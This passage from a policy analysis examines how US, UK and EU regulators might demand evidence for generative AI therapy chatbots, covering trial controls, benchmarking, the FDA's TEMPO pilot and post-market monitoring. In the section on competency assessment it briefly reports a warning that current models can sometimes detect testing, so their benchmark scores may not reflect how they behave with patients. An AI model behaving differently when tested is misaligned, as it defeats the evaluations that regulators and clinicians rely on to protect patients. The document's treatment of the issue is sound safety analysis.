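A maker who claims that a chatbot helps with several disorders needs more evidence than Rejoyn's maker, because Rejoyn offers one course for one illness. Chatbot makers could answer that their claims are different because patients bring a chatbot whatever is troubling them. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports a related argument from Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot. He told the committee in November 2025 that regulation should allow for patients with several disorders at once, and he warned against rigid rules tied to one diagnosis. Depression does often come with anxiety or substance use, but that doesn't reduce the evidence needed to support a broader claim. Rejoyn's claim is also fairly modest because patients use the app alongside an antidepressant, whereas offering a chatbot in place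 of therapy is a bigger claim.

Requiring the same proof for the same claim can seem harsh when a patient's alternative is no care. Philip Rutherford, a committee member from the National Council for Mental Wellbeing, argued that "something is better than nothing with appropriate controls". Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, told the committee that digital tools help most when people are getting no other care. If so, some people go without help during each year that a company spends on a trial.

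Another member, the psychiatrist Omer Liran, replied that something is better than nothing only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Nobody can know that without a comparison. The online skills training in Simon's trial also looked better than nothing, but it may have increased self-harm. A shortage of therapists is a good reason to run trials faster and pay for them publicly, but it doesn't make an untested treatment more likely to work.

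Holding chatbots to the same standard as existing digital therapeutics could also require too little evidence. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen complained at the meeting that the FDA had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. Rejoyn missed its primary endpoint, and its benefit beyond the sham was about 0.18 standard deviations. A chatbot with the same modest result would carry risks that Rejoyn can't, such as generating bad advice. So it seems reasonable to require the same proof of benefit for chatbots, but considerably more proof of safety.

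The hardest requirement to meet is that the proof apply to the product patients receive. If this is taken literally, no generative chatbot could meet it, because each conversation is new. Defenders of chatbots can reply that therapists also say things no examiner has heard, yet licensing boards let them practise because they have shown competence.

The comparison with therapists is useful but incomplete. Researchers established in trials that CBT works, and a therapist's licence shows only that this person can deliver it. A therapist who gives bad advice also harms only their own patients, while a faulty version of a chatbot may give the same bad advice to everybody who asks. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, offered a better comparison. He said that if patients had taken fluoxetine in a 12-week trial, the FDA would want to know that they were still getting fluoxetine afterwards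 (transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). Similarly, later versions of a chatbot have to behave like the tested version with the same kinds of patient, even though the words differ.

### The committee's prescription chatbot

The committee, which included three psychiatrists, a psychologist and a computer scientist, met by video on 6 November 2025. FDA staff gave it an invented case in which a doctor has diagnosed an adult with major depressive disorder. Stress sometimes makes the patient tearful, and the patient keeps refusing therapy but will try software. The doctor prescribes a large language model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The label describes it as a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

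The word "standalone" takes this product outside the existing rule for psychiatric apps, so it could not simply follow Rejoyn through 510(k) clearance.

The members agreed that trials should avoid waitlist controls. Dorsey said that a waitlist would "overstate the efficacy" of a chatbot and that nobody would accept one in a drug trial. He suggested giving the control group a basic app with wellness advice, and the treatment group the same app plus the chatbot. The psychiatrist John Torous wanted several comparisons, including a mindfulness app and a chatbot that talks about the weather. Wayne Goodman, also a psychiatrist, proposed a chatbot that offers only relaxation exercises and support as the control.

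These controls would answer different questions. Dorsey's would be the easiest to build, but participants who expected a chatbot might realise they had the lesser app. Torous's weather chatbot and Goodman's supportive one share the drawbacks of the neutral chatbot and the sympathetic listener considered earlier. In the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), FDA staff had described the ideal control as one that matches the device in everything, including time on task and ease of use, except its specific therapeutic element. They also recommended testing the blinding procedures before the main trial. But nobody at the meeting identified the therapeutic element of a conversation, and Law360 reported that the discussion produced no firm answer on controls.

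The members wanted trials to measure more than PHQ-9 scores. Torous argued for measuring how well people function, because treatment is meant to restore functioning, and Dorsey suggested counting daily steps. Liran wanted researchers to look for psychosis, isolation and the loss of friendships, which he thought most would miss because they never ask about them. Jessica Jackson, the psychologist, raised the more basic problem that a chatbot gives each patient different replies, so one patient may fail to improve after receiving replies that another never got.

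Trials can handle part of Jackson's problem, because researchers already measure the average result of therapy even though therapists adapt to each patient. Her point matters more when researchers try to explain a failure, because they would have to read the conversations to find out what treatment each patient had.

The cardiologist Thomas Maddox worried that, with so many outcomes, "nobody's ever going to make it through the approval process", and suggested leaving some of them until after release. His concern is fair, especially for small companies. A trial could keep one primary endpoint for benefit, such as an interview scored by someone who doesn't know which group the patient is in, and record the other outcomes as safety measures that don't each have to reach statistical significance.

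The advice on duration was vaguer. Torous complained about studies in which people use a product for two days and feel better on the third, and he asked for results over time. The committee's summaries give no minimum length for a trial of the prescription version. Jackson wanted the product to remind patients that it was meant to be used for, say, six or eight weeks. A trial of that length would still need several months of follow-up to show whether the benefit lasted.

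The committee's plan gave clinicians a large role. Dorsey wanted companies to test a chatbot first with a clinician overseeing it and only later without one. Goodman would check for medical causes of depression, such as thyroid disease, before prescribing a chatbot, and he expected regular reports on the patient afterwards. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, wanted patient and doctor to agree in advance on what to do if the patient needed human help, because someone in distress may not cope well with a hotline number that suddenly appears.

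Torous added that oversight would be token if one clinician watched a dashboard for five million patients. A company that plans to supervise its users less closely than Therabot's were supervised also needs a trial with less supervision, which is the reason for Dorsey's second stage.

### From prescription to self-treatment

FDA staff then changed the product step by step. Rutherford asked whether the scenario felt inherently risky to others too. Craven (2025) reported in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* that the questions sometimes left the panel speechless. The table summarises the official account of the answers.

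| Version of the chatbot | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Sold without prescription to adults who already have a diagnosis | Mild depression only, proof of the diagnosis, results equal to supervised use, long-term safety data |
| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, checks for other causes, extensive randomised trials, a way to stop or escalate |
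| Diagnoses and treats several conditions "related to sadness" | A very high standard of evidence, several kinds of assessment, long-term research |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 or younger | Large paediatric trials with specialists, continuous clinician oversight, strict limits on use |

For the first of these versions, Goodman suggested accepting only people who score below 10 on the PHQ-9, though he doubted that a self-report could guarantee that someone's depression was mild. That limit would be very restrictive, because a score of 10 is a common threshold for suspecting major depression, and participants in Rejoyn's trial began at about 15. A product with this limit would mostly reach people whose depression had already eased.

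Dorsey asked for years of safety data on thousands of people because hundreds of thousands might use the product. The rule of three suggests that his request was reasonable. If none of 3,000 users comes to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 300 cases among 300,000 users.

The committee also thought it might be important to show that an autonomous chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement. Such a trial, known as a non-inferiority trial, needs a margin, the largest loss of benefit that the researchers will accept. For the usual design, and if the two versions really are equal, the earlier rule of thumb still works with the margin in place of the effect size:

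people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (margin)²

The smaller the supervised chatbot's benefit, the larger the trial needed to show that supervision is unnecessary. A trial with a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 people per group. But if the supervised chatbot's benefit were only 0.18, as Rejoyn's was, an autonomous version with no benefit would fall within that margin and could pass. Setting the margin at half the benefit, 0.09, would prevent this, but the trial would then need nearly 2,000 people per group.

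The members disagreed about diagnosis. Joyce Ho, the computer scientist, thought it would probably be enough for a randomised trial to show that a device diagnosed about as well as people do. Goodman replied that depression has no biomarker or other ground truth, so researchers could only compare the device with clinicians, who find the diagnosis difficult. A chatbot also can't feel a thyroid or order a blood test, although it could ask whether somebody has done so.

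Clarkson noticed that because people share phones, a relative with a different illness might use a chatbot that someone else had bought. A trial would not reveal this problem. She wanted strong evidence that the chatbot doesn't harm people without major depression, which means testing it on people it isn't meant for.

### The FDA's two axes

In its discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA suggests sorting generative devices by two things: how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The second axis runs from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first:

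- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a drug

A device's risk depends on more than whether it acts on its own. A device that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less dangerous than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Some devices that only give information are also considered high-risk because of what people may do with it. Innolitics cites the FDA's examples of advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and on how to adjust insulin.

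The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it gets more personal and specific, even without words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also move gradually from general information to instructions. For devices that refer people to other care, the FDA is considering both missed and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that refers everybody to an emergency department may cause anxiety, waste resources and lead patients to ignore it.

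Three mental health products might go on the axes as follows. The placements are an interpretation, not the FDA's.

| Product | Independence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| App that shows patients with a diagnosis a coping "skill of the day" | Information, non-directive | Limited |
| The committee's prescription chatbot for major depression | Information that directs action, or autonomous action | Severe if it misses a crisis |
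| Non-prescription chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression | Fully autonomous action | Severe |

The FDA currently exercises enforcement discretion over the skill-of-the-day app, so its maker needs no authorisation. If a company let a language model discuss the skill with patients, the app's regulatory category could change within a conversation. A patient might write that the breathing exercise works so well that he has stopped taking his tablets. If the chatbot congratulates him, it has in effect given advice about medication.

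A prescription chatbot is hard to place on the axis, which seems to suit devices that inform a decision or carry one out. In psychotherapy, the conversation is the treatment. When a chatbot asks a patient to test a frightening belief, it is giving information that directs an action, but it is also delivering therapy, and no clinician sees the message first. The product ranks one step above a risk score if it is classified as giving information, but at the far end of the axis if it is classified as delivering therapy. Delivering therapy seems closer to what happens to the patient. A doctor who wrote the prescription three weeks earlier may supervise the course of treatment, but does not supervise the replies.

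### Competency assessment

The FDA is considering an approach to testing such devices that resembles how doctors are assessed, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The company would assess the product that patients use, not just the foundation model.

Evaluation would begin with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of prepared tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would use those that suit its device. For a therapy chatbot, the relevant ones include recognising danger as a conversation develops, staying within its role when a user pushes it, answering rephrased messages consistently, and working equally well for people with different dialects and levels of literacy. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. A test of drug doses would probably not apply. The company would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and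 experts independent of the company would judge the answers.

Benchmarking has limits even when a company does it well. The FDA acknowledges that public tests may already be in a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients. Ho warned the committee that current models can sometimes detect testing, so their scores may not reflect how they behave with patients. She said benchmarks should complement clinical evidence, not replace it.

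The next stage, clinical confirmation, checks the device in real or realistic care. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour.

| Approach | What happens | What it can show about a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers messages that real patients wrote earlier | The quality of single replies |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs beside ordinary care, and nobody acts on its output | Also single replies, since the patient never sees them |
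| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | How it handles whole conversations |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its work on real cases | Quality and safety, but not benefit by itself |
| Prospective study | Patients use the device and researchers follow them | Whether symptoms improve, and with a randomised control, whether the device is the reason |

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That is sensible for software that summarises a scan, because an expert can check the summary against the scan. But an expert can't tell from a transcript whether a depressed patient has recovered, and only the last approach in the table would measure recovery.

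For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". A chatbot's average score could easily mislead, because the chatbot can come close to human practitioners overall and still conduct many poor sessions, as the Aarhus chatbot did. A pass mark should therefore also limit how many sessions can be poor and how poor the worst can be.

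The FDA concedes that some of these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", and it asks how large they should be. For a chatbot that claims to treat depression, it is better to use the assessments in sequence. Benchmarks and tests with actors can show whether the chatbot is safe enough to enter a trial, and the trial can show whether it treats depression. Doctors are credentialed in much the same way, because examiners test whether a doctor can deliver treatments that others have already shown to work.

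Lenz is sceptical for another reason: she thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already have to do, and that the new names may cause confusion. She also notes that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write the design requirements that pass marks are based on. This is a real gap for therapy chatbots, because a company can't choose a pass mark for "good CBT" until it has decided what the chatbot should do when a patient refuses every exercise.

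### What the FDA has left open

The FDA's paper is not guidance, and companies can't use its grid to determine which trial they must run. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA would scale evidence to risk but doesn't specify how much evidence it expects in each region of the grid. The agency also doesn't explain how the grid relates to its three device classes or which functions count as devices. Two companies with similar chatbots for depression could therefore make very different plans, with one hiring actors for a hundred conversations and the other recruiting 1,120 people for a randomised trial.

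Covington sees no sign that the FDA intends a separate standard of proof for generative AI, which fits the argument for equal treatment. But formal guidance could take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance came after that. Meanwhile, it made policy through authorisations of individual products, which included the first predetermined change control plans in 2020.

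The first chatbot to win authorisation may set the standard in the same way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as an early example from general medicine, and describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The clearance seems to conflict with the government's statement in September 2026 that no authorised device used generative AI, though Innolitics and the government may be counting differently. Either way, a product whose protocol decides what happens is a weak precedent for a chatbot whose treatment consists of the conversation.

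It is also unclear whether the FDA has the legal power to do all this. The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper doesn't address whether the approaches fall within its existing authority. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the need for legislation an unanswered question. To Lenz, the proposals for testing before release appear to fit existing processes, but those for control after release may need new powers. That matters because the FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. The law seems less of an obstacle to requiring the trial itself, since the FDA could do that through a special control.

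### Positions on the proposal

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers and foundation model suppliers, sent its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, on 19 October 2026. The Chamber supports using the two axes to plan evidence and manage risk, but opposes using them as a new classification system, because existing law already determines a device's class, predicate and route to market.

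The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between informing and directing is "not self-evident". It fears that small differences in placement could lead to very different burdens, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries. Both points are persuasive, since a company with a therapy chatbot could describe every exercise as information and so move one column to the left without changing any of the chatbot's replies.

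The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing products as riskier by default is weaker for mental health. The Chamber argues that risk depends on how an output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. By that test, information that a patient discusses at a later appointment is fairly safe. But nobody reviews a therapy chatbot's reply before the patient reads it, so the chatbot would be high risk by the Chamber's own reasoning.

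The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which might suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. Such tests would make claims more precise, though a chatbot could pass each test and still conduct a poor session.

Other companies have asked mainly for speed and regulatory restraint. Innolitics, which advises device makers and so benefits from the outcome, argues that trials before release can bankrupt a company and wants the FDA to let companies gather much of the evidence through monitoring after release. At the November 2025 hearing, Jeffrey Cooper of CooperSoft asked for clearer evidence requirements and lower fees for small businesses. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that existing policy addresses the main risks of low-risk wellness chatbots like his company's. His argument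 is consistent with equal treatment as long as the product makes no claim to treat a disorder and people don't use it to treat one.

Clinicians' organisations doubt that last condition. At the same meeting, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. Craven reports that she asked for stronger evidence before release and a public list of products that are FDA-cleared or under enforcement discretion. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. She wanted larger trials with appropriate controls and no use for now of high-risk models that are causing harm. Therabot's trial had already reported large benefits, but against a waitlist, so her judgement of the evidence depends on how much weight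 a waitlist control deserves.

Patient and consumer advocates went further. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many young people use them for support. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called 510(k) review inappropriate for mental health chatbots and wanted randomised trials for any that seek De Novo classification or premarket approval. Abrams wanted changes in a model's behaviour to be tested before release, and thought children should not use autonomous therapy tools until trials had shown the tools were safe and effective in adults.

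Zuckerman's proposal is easiest to defend for the first chatbot, which probably couldn't use 510(k) clearance anyway. The case is less clear for later chatbots, which might cite the first as a predicate. A special control requiring a separate trial of each new chatbot would address her concern without abolishing the 510(k) route.

### Requirements in the UK and the EU

The UK decides separately whether a company may sell a product and whether the health service should use it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) deals with the first question. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether software counts as a medical device depends on both its purpose and its functions, so a chatbot that treats depression would count, while static advice generally would not.

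The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) places software that treats a condition in the highest of the three tiers in its evidence standards framework. For this tier, NICE expects evidence that the software is effective compared with relevant existing care, which is closer to what a clinic needs to know than a comparison with a sham. NICE can also recommend early use while companies collect more evidence, as it did in 2023 for several digital therapies for depression and anxiety that patients use with a clinician's support.

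In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device, with more outside scrutiny as the risk rises. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, the lower of two middle classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. The maker of a depression chatbot would have to explain why a missed suicidal message doesn't put its product in a higher class. The regulation doesn't require a randomised trial of all such software. Germany has a separate test of benefit, but it applies only when a company wants public insurers to pay.

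A company could therefore meet the legal conditions for sale in Britain or Germany and still lack the comparison that NICE or a German insurer wants. The FDA asks for clinical data on psychiatric apps before they go on sale, so companies selling in the US need to produce more of their evidence before launch.

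## Monitoring and updating chatbots after release

Post-market monitoring means collecting safety and performance data on a product that patients already use, and acting on them. The maker of a scripted app mostly learns how far ordinary patients get through the lessons. A chatbot's maker has more to learn, because some harms are too rare for any trial to reveal, patients send messages that no tester thought of, and new foundation models come into use after release.

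### Ways to monitor a product

Passive reporting relies on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. US device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and doctors and patients can report problems too. In active surveillance, the maker or a regulator looks for problems, for example by telephoning every patient after a month. An outcome registry enrols a product's users and records the same outcomes for all of them at fixed times. A post-market trial randomly assigns patients in ordinary care to different groups.

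| Method | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reporting | Strange events, such as a chatbot giving instructions for an overdose | Harm that looks like the illness itself, and how often any harm occurs |
| Active surveillance | How often known harms occur among users | Whether they would have occurred anyway |
| Outcome registry | Long-term symptoms and differences between kinds of patient | Outcomes in people who stop answering |
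| Post-market trial | Whether the product causes a benefit or a fairly common harm | Very rare harms, and effects on people who refuse to join |

Passive reporting works poorly for therapy chatbots. If a depressed man harms himself two weeks after his last conversation, his doctor will probably blame the depression and may not know that he used a chatbot.

Active surveillance would find patients who harmed themselves, but might not show that anything was wrong with the chatbot. In Simon's trial of online skills training for people with frequent suicidal thoughts, an estimated 39 in every 1,000 patients offered the training harmed themselves within 18 months, compared with 31 in every 1,000 in usual care. Researchers who followed only the patients offered the training might not have worried, because 39 in 1,000 is a believable rate for this group.

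Published monitoring of prescription apps has mostly measured use and benefit. The study of 602 reSET patients, for example, showed how many lessons they finished, but it had no control group and little outcome data on patients who stopped using the app. German insurers' figures cover far more patients, but they count activated codes and costs, which are weak evidence of recovery. The app-store reviews that Lakhan analysed were in effect passive reports, and were useful for finding activation codes that didn't work. None of these sources is well suited to detecting rare harms.

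According to the FDA summary of their November 2025 meeting, the agency's outside advisers thought chatbot monitoring should mirror the evidence gathered before release and follow trends over time, and that prescribers should be able to see how patients use the product. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) adds that the advisers called for robust definitions of adverse events and clear ways to report them. Without such definitions, makers might not report crises that the chatbot missed but that ended harmlessly.

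### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is testing early release with monitoring in TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot it announced in December 2025. A selected company can supply a device that the FDA has not authorised to patients in ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that pays for results, and collect data for a later application. The process below comes from the FDA's formal notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), and its web page for applicants, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

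1. **Eligibility.** The maker must be based in the US and have a finished device that the FDA has not yet authorised for the proposed use. Patients must use it alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for one of the listed conditions, which include depression and anxiety. The FDA turns away devices that could pose a serious risk.
2. **Request.** The maker states the intended use and names the legal requirements that it wants the FDA not to enforce. These may include authorisation before sale, the rules for experimental devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethics committees.
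3. **Data plan.** The FDA asks some applicants for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. It also asks how they will reduce risks and collect data, what results they are aiming for and how they will analyse them.
4. **Interim reports.** The maker proposes how often to report adverse events, new risks and progress. The FDA gives every six months as an example.
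5. **Application.** The FDA expects the maker to use the data to seek 510(k) clearance or another authorisation, on a timetable that the two discuss. It may ask for further data, and taking part in the pilot does not mean that it will say yes.

The FDA plans to accept up to about ten makers into the pilot in each of four clinical areas. These makers may offer their devices under the pilot only for care within ACCESS, which limits how many people a bad product could reach. The requirement that a clinician supervise treatment would probably also exclude a standalone chatbot like the one the FDA's advisers discussed.

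Asking for the analysis plan in advance is a strength because it stops a company from choosing its best-looking outcome afterwards. But six months is a long interval for a chatbot whose maker may change it several times a month, and serious events would need much faster reporting.

Much about the pilot is also vague. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence a company needs to join the pilot. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* found no stated limit on how long a device can stay in, no process for removing one, and no clear consequence if its results are poor. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) argues that the pilot conflicts with the agency's earlier warnings about unauthorised health devices, which treated authorisation as necessary for safety.

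The FDA (2026) announced the first participant, the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom, on 22 July. By 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, three more had joined: Cadence, which makes a tool for managing high blood pressure, and the mental health companies SonderMind and Limbic. SonderMind's product is an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also in therapy or taking medication. The pilot appears to have added no more participants and published no results by early December 2026.

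### Limbic's Unpacked

Unpacked gives Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety a course of CBT by telephone. An AI voice agent conducts scheduled 20-minute sessions, and patients can also check in at any hour. They don't need a smartphone or an internet connection, which suits a service whose patients are mostly over 65.

Licensed clinicians employed by Limbic's medical group supervise the treatment. Limbic says in a press release carried by City AM that these clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive real-time safety alerts, and can adjust the treatment or take it over. If a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician follows an established crisis procedure. Limbic planned to begin the rollout on 27 August 2026.

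The quality of this oversight depends on how many patients each clinician supervises. Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the AI lets the company "massively increase the number of patients that we can support" (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). Suppose a clinician supervises 200 patients who each have two 20-minute sessions a week. That is about 133 hours of conversation a week, so the clinician would have to rely mostly on summaries and alerts. Limbic's results will be hard to interpret without the actual number of patients per clinician.

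According to Giese, Unpacked is not for patients with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, or for those over 80 who show signs of frailty. MedTech Dive adds that patients must speak English. These exclusions are prudent for a first release, but they limit what a good safety record would show. If a patient becomes suicidal in week five and a clinician removes her from the service, the results should still include her outcome, because leaving out such cases would make Unpacked look safer than it is.

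Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and use. It measures symptoms with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. According to its page for doctors' organisations, *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, Medicare pays Limbic only when patients measurably improve. Limbic's income and its application to the FDA may therefore depend on the same scores. The scores may still be accurate, but patients may give more favourable answers to a service they like. An outside interviewer could check a random sample at little cost.

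The FDA's selection of Unpacked does not show that it works. Limbic's chief executive says the company submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies, but Giese notes that the public record doesn't show exactly what the FDA reviewed. The best-known of the nine studies tested single text sessions with volunteers, so the telephone service may be the first test of a full course delivered by voice to patients of this kind.

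Limbic also offers to use insurance claims to find suitable patients and enrol them in their doctor's name, with the doctor's approval and an opt-out period. ACCESS separately requires "enhanced consent", in which patients learn that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data. This consent needs care because a patient who gets a call arranged in her doctor's name might assume that the treatment is established.

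### Monitoring in exchange for proof

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. TEMPO applies this idea to a few unauthorised products, and the FDA is asking whether it could also apply to authorisation decisions.

Innolitics, whose author proposed the same exchange to the FDA's advisers in 2024, argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, when the company has no income. Monitoring covers the version people are using and can catch failures nobody predicted. The argument is strong for rare harms, because a successful product can reach thousands of patients, more than most companies could recruit for a trial.

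Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the telemedicine lobby wants the FDA to compare devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which in a rural area may be a wait of several months or no care at all. This comparison is fair, but it still has to be made, because some people recover while they wait.

Monitoring alone can't replace a trial of benefit, mainly because it has no control group. A company could diligently monitor a chatbot and report that users improved every quarter, even if the chatbot worked no better than the sham app in Rejoyn's trial.

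Leaving out patients who drop out distorts the results further. Suppose 1,000 patients start using a chatbot, and 5% of the 600 who finish get worse, compared with 15% of the 400 who leave. The overall rate is 9%, but data from finishers alone would show 5%.

| | Patients | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 600 | 30 |
| Left early | 400 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 |

The company's data would show that 5% of patients got worse when the true figure is 9%. The chatbot also has no record of what patients don't tell it. A patient may stop taking their tablets or see less of their friends, and their weekly scores might not show either change.

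Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can act on the results. The FDA can order a recall when a device would probably cause serious harm or death, but a chatbot that is only ineffective would not meet that test. Removing a product can be hard even under a scheme designed to allow it, as the German dispute over the migraine app sinCephalea showed. Giese expects the FDA to make monitoring a routine special control for generative devices, but finds it unclear how the agency would enforce that requirement.

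The FDA may not want to let data collected after release fill gaps in the evidence. Lenz recalls that existing guidance already permits this for some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow it.

Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward makes sense for rare harms and the effects of updates, which trials before release handle badly. It makes much less sense for finding out whether the chatbot treats depression. A trial of about a thousand people can answer that question, but monitoring without a control group can't, even with a million users.

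A pilot could still supply some of that proof if it included a control group. Suppose a company finds 10,000 eligible patients in insurance claims but can contact only half of them in the first six months. It could choose that half by lottery. Researchers could then compare hospital stays and deaths between the two halves, including patients who declined the service or stopped using it, much as Simon's team did. Claims don't record symptoms, so researchers would need to survey a sample from each half about them. The FDA's published requirements for TEMPO don't include such a comparison, although it would cost little and wouldn't delay treatment beyond what the company had already planned.

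### A workable monitoring scheme

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's discussion paper mentions three methods: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. These are useful, but they all examine the chatbot, and a monitoring scheme also has to follow the patients. The example in this section is a chatbot with 5,000 patients and 50,000 conversations a month.

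**Transcripts.** Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month. An LLM evaluator can score them all, and clinicians can read those with a crisis alarm or a poor score, perhaps 1,000. They also need to read a random sample of the other 49,000, because the evaluator may miss some kinds of harm. If they read 1,000 of these and find no missed crisis, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 1,000, or 147 missed crises that month. Finding none in 3,000 would lower the limit to 49, but reading that many would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. The maker could spread the reading over several months, provided the chatbot doesn't change during that time.

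**Checks on the evaluator.** Clinicians should score some transcripts without seeing the evaluator's marks, and repeat this whenever the chatbot's or the evaluator's model changes. The evaluator also runs on a foundation model, and if the supplier updates it, the chatbot's scores may change even though its conversations haven't.

To track symptoms, patients could complete the PHQ-9 at the start, every two weeks, at the end and three months later. Staff should telephone those who stop answering, and the maker should publish how many scores are missing. Hospital and death records can provide some information about patients nobody can reach.

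**Crisis follow-up.** After a chatbot sends a patient a helpline number, its maker needs to know what happened to the patient. A clinician could call on the same day, then after a week and after a month, and record whether the patient got help. The maker could also use these calls to count false alarms.

The maker has to set stopping thresholds in advance, because after a bad month it may be tempted to explain the results away. Some events, such as the chatbot encouraging self-harm, should pause the service after a single case. For harms that also occur without the chatbot, the threshold has to allow for chance. For example, a maker that expects five serious events a month might decide to investigate at ten.

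| True average | Chance of ten or more in a month |
|---|---|
| 5 a month, as expected | 3% |
| 10 a month, twice as many | 54% |

If the true rate doubled, this threshold would detect it within three months about 90% of the time. It would also produce at least one false alarm in about a third of years. Reaching ten should therefore start an urgent review by people outside the company and stop new enrolments. Current patients should keep their care unless the review finds a danger, because cutting off 5,000 depressed people overnight could also cause harm.

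**Privacy.** Deleting names from a transcript may not hide the patient's identity. A village teacher who describes her divorce, for example, is easy to identify. The maker can limit this risk by letting only a few reviewers read transcripts, logging each access, and deleting transcripts after a fixed period. Patients should learn before they start that a person may read what they say. Some will then say less or refuse to take part, which makes the sample less representative, but secret review would be worse. Since several companies in this field have gone bankrupt, the consent form should also explain what would happen to the transcripts in a sale.

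### Changes authorised in advance

FDA guidance divides a predetermined change control plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA agrees to the plan when it authorises the device. The manufacturer can then introduce a change covered by the plan without a new submission, provided the change passes the agreed tests.

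For a depression chatbot, the plan might cover a new foundation model, a better crisis detector or clearer wording. It could not reasonably cover treating bipolar disorder, admitting teenagers or removing the clinician, because each would change who the product is for or how they use it. Many changes fall in between, and the FDA is asking which changes a company could document in its own records and which should need authorisation first.

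A protocol for replacing the foundation model could run as follows:

1. Repeat the fixed tests of components, such as the crisis detector.
2. Run new conversations with simulated patients and actors, with a separate pass mark for each important group of patients.
3. Give the new model to a random half of new patients and keep the other half on the old one.
4. Compare symptoms and harmful replies, and return to the old model if the new one crosses a threshold set in advance.

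The third step gives the maker a control group in ordinary care. Ruling out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would again take about 400 patients per group, which a service with 5,000 patients could manage. But the old model has to stay available throughout. If enrolling 800 patients takes ten weeks and the course lasts another ten, the supplier would have to keep the old model running for about five months after releasing the new one.

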